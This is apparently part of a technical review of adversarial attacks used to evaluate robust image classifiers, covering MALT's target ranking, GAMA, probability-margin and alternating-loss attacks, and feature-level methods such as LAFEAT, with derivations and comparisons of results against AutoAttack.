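The shortcut fails on images where only classes outside the top T are reachable. This can't happen on CIFAR-10 with T = 9, but AutoAttack also uses nine targets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where they cover only a small share of the wrong classes. Melamed and colleagues found ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but a search targeting the class with the 18th- or 52nd-highest logit succeeded.

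### Ranking classes by estimated distance

Melamed and colleagues' attack, MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), chooses which wrong classes to target by estimating how far the image is from each one. "Mesoscopic" refers to the typical distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example, over which they expect a network to be almost linear.

The estimate is the ℓ₂ distance given earlier for linear classifiers, and its derivation is short. With logits z_i(x) = w_i · x + b_i, the correct class y leads a wrong class t at the original image x by

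g_t = z_y(x) − z_t(x) = (w_y − w_t) · x + b_y − b_t.

A change δ lets t catch up if (w_t − w_y) · δ is at least g_t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product can't exceed ‖w_t − w_y‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. The change must therefore have a length of at least

g_t / ‖w_t − w_y‖₂,

and it has exactly that length if it points in the direction of w_t − w_y. At that point the two classes are tied, and any further step in the same direction puts t ahead.

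Suppose class A's logit is 1 below the correct class's logit and class B's is 3 below. The gradient difference w_t − w_y has an ℓ₂ norm of 1 for A and 6 for B. Dividing each logit gap by its norm gives a distance of 1/1 = 1 for A and 3/6 = 0.5 for B. Ranking by logits would put A first, but B is closer, and an attacker limited to changes of length 0.7 could reach only B.

In their lemma, Melamed and colleagues leave out the biases and subtract the correct class's logit from the wrong class's, so the numerator is negative. They select the class with the smallest value, which, taken literally, would be the farthest one. Their algorithm includes the biases but has the same reversed sign, so the nearest classes have the scores closest to zero, and the attack has to start with the highest score.

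For a neural network, the gradients of the logits at the original image take the place of the weights. MALT runs as follows:

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. Compute the gradient of each one's logit and use it to estimate the distance to that class.
3. Run APGD with the targeted DLR loss towards the nine nearest classes, starting with the closest, and stop at the first error.

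FAB and the older DeepFool attack had already used the same linear estimate, applying it at every step to decide where to go next. MALT applies it once, before the search begins, so its ranking is useful only if the estimate still roughly holds farther from the image.

Melamed and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem about two-layer networks whose training inputs all lie in a linear subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Training changes the first-layer weights only within that subspace, so their perpendicular components keep their random initial values. The perpendicular part of the gradient combines the contributions of many neurons with these random weights. A perpendicular step changes this part by only a small fraction if the step is short compared with the square root of the number of perpendicular dimensions.

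However, the theorem covers a network with a single output that separates two classes, so there is only one wrong class and nothing to rank. It also requires an activation function whose slope never falls below some positive value, which excludes the common ReLU function. The theorem makes the linear approximation more plausible but doesn't prove that MALT picks the right targets.

There is also a mismatch between the score and the tests. The score uses the ℓ₂ norm, but Melamed and colleagues tested MALT under ℓ∞ limits. If each input value may change by at most ε, the most that t can gain on y is ε · ‖w_t − w_y‖₁, so the ℓ∞ distance is

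g_t / ‖w_t − w_y‖₁.

The two norms can rank classes differently. Suppose the images in the example have 100 input values. The gradient difference for class A is 0.1 at every input value, and for class B it is 6 at one value and zero elsewhere. The ℓ₂ norms are still 1 and 6, but the ℓ₁ norms are 10 and 6. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the distance is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A is now the better target.

Such a reversal requires the two classes' gradients to be spread very differently over the image, which may be rare within the same network. A score with the ℓ₁ norm would match the ℓ∞ threat model and take no more computation.

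### How much MALT gains

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with the full AutoAttack ensemble on nine robust models from RobustBench, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The test sets have 10,000 and 5,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on ImageNet.

| Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images broken | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
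| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, Wang group | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.36 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, Wang group | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, Cui group | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, Gowal group | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.42 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.18 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.22 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.86 |
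| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.02 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.00 |

MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke on these models, using a single type of attack instead of an ensemble. It lowered measured robust accuracy only slightly further, by at most seven images in 10,000.

The CIFAR-100 comparison also favours MALT, because Melamed and colleagues ran it five times on each model and kept the best result, but took AutoAttack's figures from the RobustBench website. They write that they counted extra broken images only where MALT's target was outside the nine highest logits, so the new ranking did contribute. But AutoAttack might also have broken some of those images with five attempts. On ImageNet they ran AutoAttack themselves, because different software versions gave slightly different accuracies.

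The saving in time is much clearer. If no attack succeeds on an image, MALT needs 1,000 backward passes through the network, which compute gradients, and 900 forward passes, which compute only the logits. AutoAttack needs 1,900 backward and 7,827 forward passes. AutoAttack therefore takes 5.1 times as long as MALT if both kinds of pass take the same time (9,727 passes in total against 1,900), and 4.0 times as long if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

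Melamed and colleagues timed MALT and AutoAttack on five random samples per model, each with 4% of the test images. MALT was about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. They attribute the smaller speed-up on CIFAR-100 to AutoAttack breaking a larger share of images early, since it doesn't run its remaining attacks on those.

Nearly all of this saving comes from leaving out the rest of AutoAttack. Square Attack alone uses 5,000 of the 9,727 passes. APGD-T, with its usual nine targets, needs 1,800 passes, so MALT needs about 6% more passes than APGD-T by itself. The extra errors come from the new ranking, and the speed-up depends on that ranking being good enough to make the other attacks unnecessary.

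Melamed and colleagues also compared the two rankings on Swin-L, using APGD with nine targets for both. With MALT's ranking, more of the successful attacks used the first target, and the total number of successes was higher. Scoring all the wrong classes instead of the top 100 left robust accuracy unchanged at 59.84%, so the cut-off did not weaken the attack on this model. Using MALT's ranking with FAB instead of APGD gave a weaker attack, with robust accuracy at 60.64%.

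On CIFAR-10, the ranking can't add new targets, but it could still save time by trying the most promising class first.

All nine models in the comparison are robustly trained networks on which gradient attacks work well. MALT uses gradients both to choose target classes and to attack them, so a defence that makes gradients uninformative could make both steps fail. On the discontinuous classifier by Xiao and colleagues, for example, AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack was much stronger than its gradient attacks. Melamed and colleagues call for tests on more models and datasets, but independent tests of MALT from 2025 and 2026 seem to be rare or nonexistent.

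## Single runs that approach multi-target strength

Searching towards nine wrong classes takes nine times as many steps as one untargeted run of the same length. Since 2020, several groups have tried to get most of the benefit of a multi-target search with fewer steps, by changing where a run starts or which loss it uses at each stage. On highly ranked robust models, the best of these attacks comes within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack with 100 steps per image. It misses some errors that a targeted search finds, and similar attacks miss many more on some unusual defences.

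### Starting points with different outputs

Restarts help only if they lead the search to different places. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that random starting points often differ in their pixels but hardly at all in their logits. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits at two random starts was 0.38. When the logits are so similar, the same wrong class will usually rank second at every start, and an attack using the margin loss will target that class each time.

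Their solution, output-diversified initialisation, draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class before each run. It then takes two signed gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits:

x(k+1) = Proj[ x(k) + η · sign( ∇(w · z(x(k))) ) ],

where w holds the weights, z the logits, and η is the step size. The ordinary attack starts from the resulting point. Each new draw favours a different mixture of classes, so a series of restarts resembles a multi-target search with random targets, although a draw may also favour the correct class. The average distance between the logits rose to 6.41. Ordinary PGD with the same number of steps raised it only to 0.43.

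Tashiro and colleagues ran the main attack for two fewer steps when using the new starts, so that both kinds of start took equal computation. With 20 restarts, the new starts lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model, from 43.5% to 42.3% on the ImageNet denoising network, and from 90.31% to 90.21% on the Mądry group's digit classifier. The CIFAR-10 result took 400 steps per image and was slightly lower than the 44.51% that tuned PGD reached with 180,000. A tuned version of the attack with the new starts, using 20 runs of 150 steps, reached 44.00%, within 0.05 points of MultiTargeted, which used 60 times as many steps.

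Tashiro and colleagues suggest that MNIST gains least because its model is less non-linear. But when Gowal and colleagues earlier measured linearity within the allowed set, CIFAR-10 models appeared more linear than MNIST models. Both observations may be correct, because a deep network can have many non-linear layers and still be almost linear over a small region, but neither group isolated the cause.

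Output-diversified starts help most on models where random starts fail. On the adversarial interpolation model, where a hundred random restarts barely helped PGD, Ma and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 73.12% with the margin loss, but 50.85% with output-diversified starts and five restarts. The method still relies on restarts because a single draw of weights may favour the wrong mixture.

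### Rewarding the classes that gain most

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, changed the loss instead. An untargeted search can commit itself in its first few steps to a class that it will never reach. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

L = p_m(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x₀)‖₂²,

where p(x′) is the vector of all class probabilities, m is the most probable wrong class and x₀ is the starting point. The first two terms are a margin loss computed from probabilities instead of logits. The third rewards any change in the probabilities since the start. On CIFAR-10, λ begins at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, after which only the margin remains.

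The gradient of the third term is

2λ Σ_i [ p_i(x′) − p_i(x₀) ] ∇p_i(x′).

GAMA pushes hardest towards the classes that have gained the most probability. Suppose the first step lowers the correct class's probability from 0.60 to 0.48, and raises class A's from 0.30 to 0.32 and class B's from 0.10 to 0.20. A plain margin loss would still push only towards A, the runner-up. With λ = 50, GAMA weights the gradient of A's probability by 3 and that of B's by 10. Like MALT's ranking, this weighting accounts for how fast a class is catching up as well as how far behind it is.

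Sriramanan and colleagues built up the attack one part at a time on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, using a single run of 100 steps.

| Loss or attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61% |
| Margin between logits | 54.19% |
| Margin between probabilities | 53.94% |
| Margin between probabilities, with the distance term | 53.73% |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% |

More than half of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from the ordinary margin loss. The distance term adds 0.21 points, and the remaining refinements, including starting at a random corner of the allowed set, add 0.44. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, similarly objected that the distance term in the submitted version seemed to help much less than the margin loss. The same reviewer noted that the term is zero at the start, so it can't influence the first step and can only amplify whatever that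 step has begun.

GAMA needs no more steps than ordinary PGD. Sriramanan and colleagues report that the untargeted FAB attack, the next strongest in their comparison, takes about six times as long.

### Changing the loss during the run

Margin decomposition, the attack Ma and colleagues designed for imbalanced gradients, splits each run into two stages. In a run of 100 steps, the first 20 maximise only one term of the margin loss, either the runner-up's logit, z_m, or the negative of the correct class's logit, −z_y. The other 80 maximise the full margin, z_m − z_y. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks gradually to zero. Successive restarts alternate between the two terms in the first stage, so trying both takes at least two runs.

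The schedule adds no gradient computations. Ma and colleagues interpret its first stage as a search for a good starting point. They compared margin decomposition with four untargeted attacks, including PGD with output-diversified starts, on 17 CIFAR-10 defences, and it gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 17, by 0.54 to 6.41 points.

In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) tested a simpler attack that divides a run into equal stages and uses a different standard loss in each, because no single loss is best on every model. Each stage continues from where the previous one stopped. They ran the attack for 100 steps, with no restarts and a fixed step size, on 25 robust models across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

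Fifty steps on cross-entropy followed by fifty on the margin loss beat 100 steps on either loss alone on every model, by 0.42 to 2.64 points. Replacing the margin loss with DLR barely changed the results, probably because the two losses are so similar. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, reversing the order weakened the attack by 0.2 to 0.9 points. When cross-entropy comes first, the attack explores several wrong classes before it concentrates on one.

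Part of the benefit could come simply from trying two losses. To test this, Antoniou and colleagues ran 50 steps with each loss separately, both from the original image, and counted an image as broken if either run succeeded. This was stronger than either loss alone, but the alternating attack was stronger still on all 15 models, by 0.11 to 0.46 points with the same number of steps. The second loss therefore benefits from the first loss's progress. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's attack relies on a similar effect, taking its first gradient from cross-entropy and then using DLR.

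Antoniou and colleagues suspect that GAMA and margin decomposition also work mainly because they change the loss during the run. They compared their alternating three-loss attack with each rival on the CIFAR-10 models, using the rival's step sizes. Their attack was usually slightly stronger, but the results differed by less than half a point on all but one model, where it beat GAMA by 1.10 points. Such similar results from such different losses support their suspicion but don't prove it, as Antoniou and colleagues acknowledge for GAMA.

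MOS-Attack, which Guo and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025, optimises several losses together instead of in turn. It searches for a small set of adversarial examples that together perform well on all the losses. Each example needs its own gradients, so the computation grows with the size of the set.

### A margin between probabilities

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) of Xie and colleagues is based on the loss

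PM = p_m − p_y,

the same margin between probabilities that Sriramanan and colleagues had used in GAMA. Xie and colleagues neither cite GAMA nor compare their attack with it, but they explain more fully why this loss might work.

Their explanation starts from the identity that links the ordinary margin loss to the two cross-entropy losses. With CE = −log p_y for the untargeted loss and TCE = log p_m for the one targeted at the runner-up,

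CE + TCE = z_m − z_y.

A second identity gives the gradient of the probability margin. The gradient of any probability p is p times the gradient of log p, so

∇PM = ∇p_m − ∇p_y = p_m ∇log p_m − p_y ∇log p_y = p_m ∇TCE + p_y ∇CE.

The probability margin thus combines the same two gradients as the ordinary margin, but weights each by a probability instead of counting them equally. The weights change as the attack proceeds. Collecting the terms for any third class i shows that its logit receives the weight

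(p_y − p_m) · p_i.

While the correct class is well ahead, this weight is positive and the attack also raises the other wrong classes. As the runner-up approaches the correct class, the weight shrinks to zero. When the two are level (p_m = p_y), the gradient points in the same direction as that of the ordinary margin loss.

The next table shows how each loss divides its upward push between the two wrong classes of a three-class model. The probabilities are invented.

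| Probabilities (correct, runner-up, third) | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Ordinary margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 60% / 40% | 77% / 23% | 100% / 0% |
| 0.42, 0.40, 0.18 | 69% / 31% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 0% |

When the runner-up class needs only a little more push to overtake the true class, cross-entropy still directs almost a third of its push toward the third class, while the probability margin directs almost none there. The probability margin shifts from exploring to concentrating gradually and separately for each image, whereas Antoniou and colleagues schedule that shift in advance.

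PMA combines this loss with the two-stage schedule of margin decomposition. It maximises either p_m or −p_y alone for the first 25 of 100 steps, then the full probability margin. In Xie and colleagues' algorithm, a single run uses −p_y in the first stage. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, and taking the sign removes this positive factor. A single run of PMA is therefore a cross-entropy attack for 25 steps, followed by 75 steps on the probability margin.

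The loss also shares a weakness with cross-entropy. When a very confident model's probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, both weighted gradients become zero, so PMA would probably need rescaled logits on a model such as the Atzmon network.

### Results on 29 leaderboard models

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They first ran PGD for 100 steps with each loss, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the schedule. The table gives average differences in percentage points, calculated from their accuracy figures. The "best standard loss" is the strongest of cross-entropy, margin and DLR on each model.

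| Dataset | Models | Probability margin vs best standard loss | Further gain from PMA's schedule | Remaining gap to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The new loss was stronger than the three standard ones on all 29 models, and its advantage was larger on datasets with more classes. With many wrong classes, the current runner-up is perhaps less likely to be the best target, so pushing towards other classes for longer may help.

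On CIFAR-10, however, the schedule contributes about three times as much as the loss. Without the schedule, the probability margin was weaker than the alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues on 28 of the 29 models. The complete PMA was stronger than the alternating attack on every model, but by more than 0.20 points on only two.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than PMA on 26 of the models, by at most 0.37 points. PMA gave the lower accuracy on two, by 0.03 points each, and the two attacks tied on the remaining one. Xie and colleagues report that AutoAttack takes 4,900 steps per image and that PMA runs in about 3% of the time.

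PMA also takes about as long as PGD with any of the standard losses, so its advantage over them does not come from extra computation. Dividing the same 100 steps among several restarts made PMA weaker. On the six models in Xie and colleagues' test, five runs of 20 steps gave a robust accuracy 0.23 to 0.46 points higher than one run of 100. They did not try dividing the steps among nine targets, which would have left only 11 steps for each.

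### A test on a million images

An attack that is 30 times faster allows much larger tests. Xie and colleagues selected a million images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images, after removing error messages, icons and statistical outliers. These images have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers measured "relative robustness", the share of images on which an attack fails to change the model's original prediction, right or wrong.

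A 100-step PMA attack on the top five ImageNet models on RobustBench left relative robustness above 59% on the ImageNet test images but below 19% on the new images, and the ranking of the models changed. On the new images, relative robustness was 3.56 to 11.86 points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy.

Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of image matters more than the number, although they describe the fall as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. They estimated that AutoAttack would need several months for the full set, so they ran it on a random sample of 10,000 images. On that sample PMA gave 16.5% to 18.0%, also far below the ImageNet figures. Many web pictures may not fit any ImageNet class well. Their leading logits would then be close together, and a small change could easily alter the prediction.

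The sample shows that PMA remains a good substitute for AutoAttack on unfamiliar images. AutoAttack's figures were only 0.10 to 0.76 points lower, but it took 22,328 seconds, compared with 718 for PMA, on the one model for which Xie and colleagues give running times.

### What several targets still add

A better loss narrows the gap between untargeted and multi-target attacks but doesn't close it. When Xie and colleagues added a nine-target APGD attack to PMA, robust accuracy fell on all 29 models, by 0.05 to 0.52 points. The combined attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's result on every model, in a quarter of the time. But the nine targeted searches add 900 steps, so this result alone doesn't show that using multiple targets caused the improvement over PMA.

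Sriramanan and colleagues compared two versions of GAMA on ten CIFAR-10 defences, using 500 steps per image for each. One version used five random restarts without a target, and the other ran once towards each of the five highest-ranked wrong classes. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on all ten models, by 0.08 to 0.40 points, so targeting still helps when the loss is already good.

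A good loss can compensate for a lack of targets to a similar extent. Five untargeted restarts of GAMA did about as well as a five-target search with the plain margin loss, with GAMA ahead on four models, behind on five and level on one. A single run of GAMA, with a fifth of the steps, was at most 0.39 points behind that search. The published comparison is also fairer to the multi-target attack than the submitted version, which used five random targets according to another reviewer.

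The choice of loss seems to matter much less once an attack targets every wrong class. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with nine-target APGD on the ten CIFAR-10 models, using the probability margin, the ordinary margin or DLR as the targeted loss. The three combinations never differed by more than 0.06 points, and none was consistently best. PMA had already broken most of the vulnerable images in each combination, which may hide larger differences between the targeted attacks.

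That result doesn't extend to models with imbalanced gradients. The table covers the defences that Ma and colleagues found most misleading. It compares a 100-step untargeted attack with three multi-target attacks that each used about 1,000 steps per image.

| Training method | Margin decomposition, no target | Margin, all targets | DLR, all targets | Margin decomposition, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
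| Adversarial interpolation | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 39.39% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 39.91% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Standard adversarial training | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.52% | 44.49% |

On the first four models, trying every target with the plain margin loss was a weaker attack than untargeted margin decomposition, despite using ten times as many steps. The targeted margin is z_t − z_y, so changing the target leaves −z_y in place, and that term dominated the gradient and misdirected the search.

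Targets helped once the loss was suitable. Adding them to margin decomposition lowered robust accuracy by another 2.4 to 7.5 points on these four models, compared with 0.2 points on the model with standard adversarial training. Ma and colleagues didn't give the untargeted attack the same total number of steps, so restarting it might close some of the gap between the two attacks.

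## When attacks on internal features help

A neural network turns an image into logits through a series of intermediate layers, whose outputs are called activations, or features. The losses described so far depend only on the logits, so they can fail if the last layers make the gradient misleading. A feature-level attack uses the activations in its loss or perturbs them directly.

Researchers apply the term to several procedures that measure different things:

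| What the attack changes | What its loss uses | What its success rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, within ε | Features of the model under test | Robustness, in the same sense as PGD |
| Pixels, within ε | Features of a different model | How well errors carry over between models |
| The internal state of an image generator | Output of the model under test | Errors on images that may lie far outside ε |
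| The model's own activations | Output of the model under test | Sensitivity of the later layers |

### Matching the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tried to make a network's internal response to one image resemble its response to another. Let φ(x) be the activations of a chosen layer, x_s the source image and x_g a "guide" image from another class. The attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

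‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖₂²

while no pixel value differs from the source by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The loss doesn't mention any class.

In a test on 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, the attack altered each source image to match its guide image's features in the layer just before a standard network's logits. The network gave none of the altered images the source's label and gave 95% of them the guide's. The features matched closely enough that, for 71% of the pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class.

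Every changed label is a real error within the pixel limit, so these results count towards robust accuracy. However, the networks had no defence, and simpler attacks would also have broken them. Feature matching also tries to reach a particular image inside another class, when an ordinary attack only has to cross the nearest decision boundary. On a robust model with a small ε, this could waste much of the allowed perturbation.

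*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) introduces another ℓ∞ attack that uses internal layers and describes its strength as comparable to PGD's. Neither attack shows that attacking features is a better way to test a robust model.

### How LAFEAT works

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, gave the attacker extra classifiers that read the internal features. The attack runs as follows:

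1. Freeze the model and attach a small classifier to each residual block, a group of layers with a shortcut connection. The classifier averages each feature channel over the image and applies one linear layer. Train these classifiers on ordinary training images.
2. Choose one block to attack together with the output. The second-to-last block was usually the most useful, so the attacker can often skip the search for the best one.
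3. At each step, compute the model's logits z_o and the small classifier's logits z_l. For each set, compute the gap σ between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one.
4. Divide each set of logits by its own gap and mix them with a weight β between 0 and 1:

   z = (1 − β) · z_o / σ_o + β · z_l / σ_l.

5. Take a signed gradient step that raises the cross-entropy loss of z, with some momentum from earlier steps, and project back into the allowed set. The step size starts at 2ε and falls steadily towards zero.
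6. Stop as soon as the original model misclassifies the image. If the run fails, try other values of β, then repeat the search towards each wrong class.

The division in step 4 is the rescaling that Yu and Xu later applied to the output alone. Here it also stops one set of logits from dominating the mixture. If the correct class leads by 10 in the model's logits and by 0.5 in the small classifier's, it leads by 1 in both after the division.

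If the small classifier is already wrong, its gap is negative, and dividing its logits by the gap would reverse their order. In that case, LAFEAT uses only the model's output.

The small classifiers help determine the direction of each step, but their errors never count as successful attacks. LAFEAT's results are therefore comparable with those of PGD or AutoAttack at the same ε.

The extra gradient can help because it bypasses the last layers. A defence may make the output almost insensitive to small changes in the image while the activations still vary greatly. Yu and colleagues attacked seven published defences through the small classifiers alone, one block at a time, and many of the resulting images also fooled the full model.

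### How much the features add

Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, with ε = 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. They used 100 steps per run, six values of β, and both untargeted and targeted searches. The table shows robust accuracy on nine of the defences.

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets (the Atzmon network) | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.81% |
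| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.93% | 34.22% | 33.39% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
| Manifold regularisation (Jin and Rinard) | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% |
| Polytope conformity loss | 19.42% | 0.28% | 0.06% |
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.44% | 43.41% | 43.29% |

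LAFEAT gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 20 models, with a median difference of 0.13 points. The difference was largest where ordinary PGD had most overestimated robustness. On the first seven models in the table, where PGD's figure was at least 19 points above AutoAttack's, LAFEAT's was 0.22 to 2.26 points below AutoAttack's. On the other 13 models, it was 0.06 to 0.37 points below.

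Even on the misleading models, attacks without internal features account for most of the improvement over PGD. On the stylised defence, for example, AutoAttack lowered the estimate by 65 points and LAFEAT lowered it by another 2.3.

Some of LAFEAT's lead also comes from its loss, step sizes and multiple targets. To isolate the effect of internal features, Yu and colleagues attacked a model with standard adversarial training. The model kept 47.06% accuracy under PGD, 41.21% under untargeted LAFEAT without internal features and 41.05% with them. The features contributed 0.16 percentage points of the total six-point reduction.

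The features mattered more in a second test, on 14 defences. The researchers tried every combination of four tactics: internal features, the rescaled loss, the shrinking step size and multiple targets. The last three together beat AutoAttack on nine defences, and adding features raised that to all 14. Whatever the starting combination, adding features lowered average accuracy more than adding any other tactic.

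However, the seven defences on which PGD failed badly make up half of the 14, so they weigh heavily in these averages. The feature tactic also included the search over β, which probably gave it more runs. The two tests are consistent if attacking features helps a lot when the output gradient is misleading and very little otherwise.

A better loss on the output can fix much of the same problem. Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack uses no internal features. With a search for each wrong class, it came within 0.7 to 2.3 points of LAFEAT against feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial training. It used about 1,000 steps per image, while LAFEAT could use up to 6,000.

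LAFEAT also takes more computation than its published comparison suggests. Yu and colleagues count forward passes through the network, at most 6,000 per image for LAFEAT and 8,300 for AutoAttack. But every LAFEAT step also needs a backward pass to compute a gradient, while most of AutoAttack's passes belong to the gradient-free Square Attack. If we count both kinds, LAFEAT needs up to 12,000 passes, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack by Melamed and colleagues' count. The small classifiers add almost nothing to the time per step, but the attacker has to train them and may have to search for the best block and β.

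More computation improved the attack only slightly. With 1,000 steps per run and ten values of β, or 100,000 steps per image, LAFEAT lowered accuracy by at most another 0.10 points on any of the 20 models.

Internal features are therefore worth trying when attacks that use different output losses give results many points apart, or when a defence has changed the last layers in an unusual way. On a model with informative output gradients, they mostly add computation. Using them gains about a tenth of a point over AutoAttack, and Xie and colleagues got a similar gain on newer models without internal features, by adding a nine-target search to their probability margin attack.

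Xie and colleagues describe LAFEAT as a way to make PGD faster and more effective, but they left it out of their baselines. A direct comparison between LAFEAT and newer attacks would show whether using internal features still helps.

### Attacks that carry over to another model

An attacker who can't see the weights of one model, here called the hidden model, may create images that fool another, the source model, and hope they fool both. Images created using a loss on the source model's output may depend on details of its decision boundary that the hidden model doesn't share. The features of two networks trained on similar data are often more alike than their decision boundaries.

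Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used this idea for a targeted attack. For each source image, they picked a random wrong class, then chose from a small library the example of that class whose features were farthest from the source's. They moved the source image towards that example in feature space, much as Sabour and colleagues had done, but with ten signed gradient steps and momentum. Sabour and colleagues' images had fooled other networks 54% of the time, though usually without producing the guide's label.

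The strongest result came from attacking a DenseNet-121 and testing the images on a hidden ResNet-50, both trained on CIFAR-10 without a defence. At ε = 0.07, or about 18/255, the ResNet-50 misclassified 91.42% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack. Inkawhich and colleagues report that it gave the chosen target label 32.6% more often than under the best attack on the logits.

The result depends on the source model and the layer. Images made on DenseNet transferred better than images made on a VGG network. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) notes that this type of attack is much weaker when the source model's features are poor. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes later versions that replace the single example with a statistical model of the target class's features at several layers.

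Inkawhich and colleagues' attack changes pixels within an ordinary ℓ∞ limit and uses internal features only in the loss. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) nevertheless puts it under "latent-space attacks", next to methods that encode an image, change the encoding and decode it into a new image.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) describes an untargeted method that starts from an adversarial example found by another attack. Let d be the change this example causes in the features of a chosen layer. The method returns to the original image and searches for a new perturbation whose feature change, d′, maximises the dot product d · d′. This favours a large feature change in roughly the same direction as d. The pixel limit restricts the size of the perturbation, but the feature change it causes can still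 grow.

The method was tested on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, with ResNet18 as the source model. The ordinary attack ran for 20 steps with momentum, while the combined attack used ten steps of the ordinary attack and ten steps on the feature loss. The table shows each network's accuracy under attack.

| Network | Ordinary attack | With the feature loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (source) | 5.7% | 11.3% |
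| SENet18 | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% |

The feature loss made the attack stronger on the three hidden models but weaker on the source model, which was used to create the attack. Using a later layer worked better on the source model, lowering its accuracy to 2.3%, so the best layer for attacking other models may be the wrong one for testing the source model.

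Transfer attacks can greatly overestimate a model's worst-case accuracy. DenseNet121 kept 30.4% accuracy on adversarial images made with ResNet18, but only 6.4% when the ordinary attack used DenseNet121's own gradients, and 0.8% when the attack also used its internal features. The transfer result is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is about 30 points too high. Images can fail to transfer because the attacked model is robust, or simply because it differs from the source model.

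A dot-product loss can also favor a feature change that points well away from d. If d is (1, 0), a change of (2, 3) has a higher dot product with d than (1.5, 0) does, 2 compared with 1.5, even though (2, 3) points 56 degrees away from d. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, found that such deviations can weaken the attack and proposed a single-stage method that encourages both a good direction and a large feature change.

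### Changes made by an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. By changing its internal activations, an attacker may add a stripe, a coloured ball or another object that a person can recognise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used this method to look for weaknesses in a ResNet50 classifier trained on ImageNet.

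In the most successful version, the generator produces a square patch that covers one sixteenth of a photograph. The attack adjusts the generator's activations to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class, averaged over many photographs, patch positions and distortions such as blur and rotation, so that one patch works on many images. Other loss terms make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class.

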